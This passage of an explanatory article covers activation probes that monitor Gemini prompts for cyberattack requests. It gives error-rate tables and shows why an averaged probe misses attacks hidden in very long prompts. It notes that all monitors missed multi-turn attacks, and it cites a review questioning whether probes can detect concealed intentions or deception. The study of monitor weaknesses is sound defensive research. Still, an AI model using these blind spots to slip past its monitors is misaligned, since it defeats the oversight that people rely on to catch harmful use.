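| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
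| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.71 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 |

The ordinary linear probe missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt. It had learned only from short ones, and it averages its score over all the tokens:

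$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$, $w$ holds the probe's weights and $n$ is the length of the prompt. Suppose each token of an attack scores 10, every other token scores −1, and an average above zero sets off the alarm. An attack of 100 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 gives an average of 0.1, so the alarm goes off. The long test prompts were mostly code, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, the same attack gives an average of almost −1, so the alarm does not go off.

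The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack's score. But a longer prompt is also more likely to contain something harmless that scores high. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82% of the ordinary long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive.

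Even the selected probe raises too many false alarms to act on alone. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary short prompts. If another 100 prompts were attacks, it would catch about 91 of them, and almost 99% of its alarms would be false. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined it with a language model. They relied on the probe alone when its score was very low or very high, and sent the uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Flash reading about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. A version that sent fewer prompts to Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything, and still made fewer errors than Flash alone. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

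All the monitors still missed many attacks that developed over several messages. Kramár and colleagues conclude that monitors need both a better design and more varied training data, but that neither fully solves the problem of new kinds of input.

This is the strongest practical result for probes so far, but it depends on very little of the original claim. A good reader could tell from the text alone whether a request concerns a cyberattack. The probe reuses Gemini's processing of the prompt with little extra computation. Its success gives no direct evidence that a probe can detect something the text doesn't show, such as an intention the model conceals.

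### How far an alarm can be trusted

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection, deciding what to examine more closely, and finding sensitive information in a model's vectors. They list judging whether a model is safe or aligned from probing results as an inappropriate use, but cite the sleeper-agent probe as a case where probing is valuable. These positions are compatible if people investigate when a probe raises an alarm but don't take the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

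A lack of alerts is hard to interpret because a probe can fail without anyone noticing. When it no longer recognises what it should, it gives low scores instead of an error message. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring their tools on live data and combine them with safeguards that check the model's behaviour, so that one can catch what the other misses.

The review is also cautious about whether looking inside a model helps more than watching what it does. Instructions in the prompt often control a model's behaviour better than changes to its vectors. AI agents that audit other models have not yet clearly benefited from tools that describe a model's vectors in words. According to Barez and colleagues, many researchers' assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is "largely untested".

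They ask researchers to state how much of a model they have examined. Suppose a team looks for the parts of a network that produce deception, checks the 10% of connections that seem most important, and finds nothing. The team should report that it found nothing in that 10%, and shouldn't claim that the model has no mechanism for deception.
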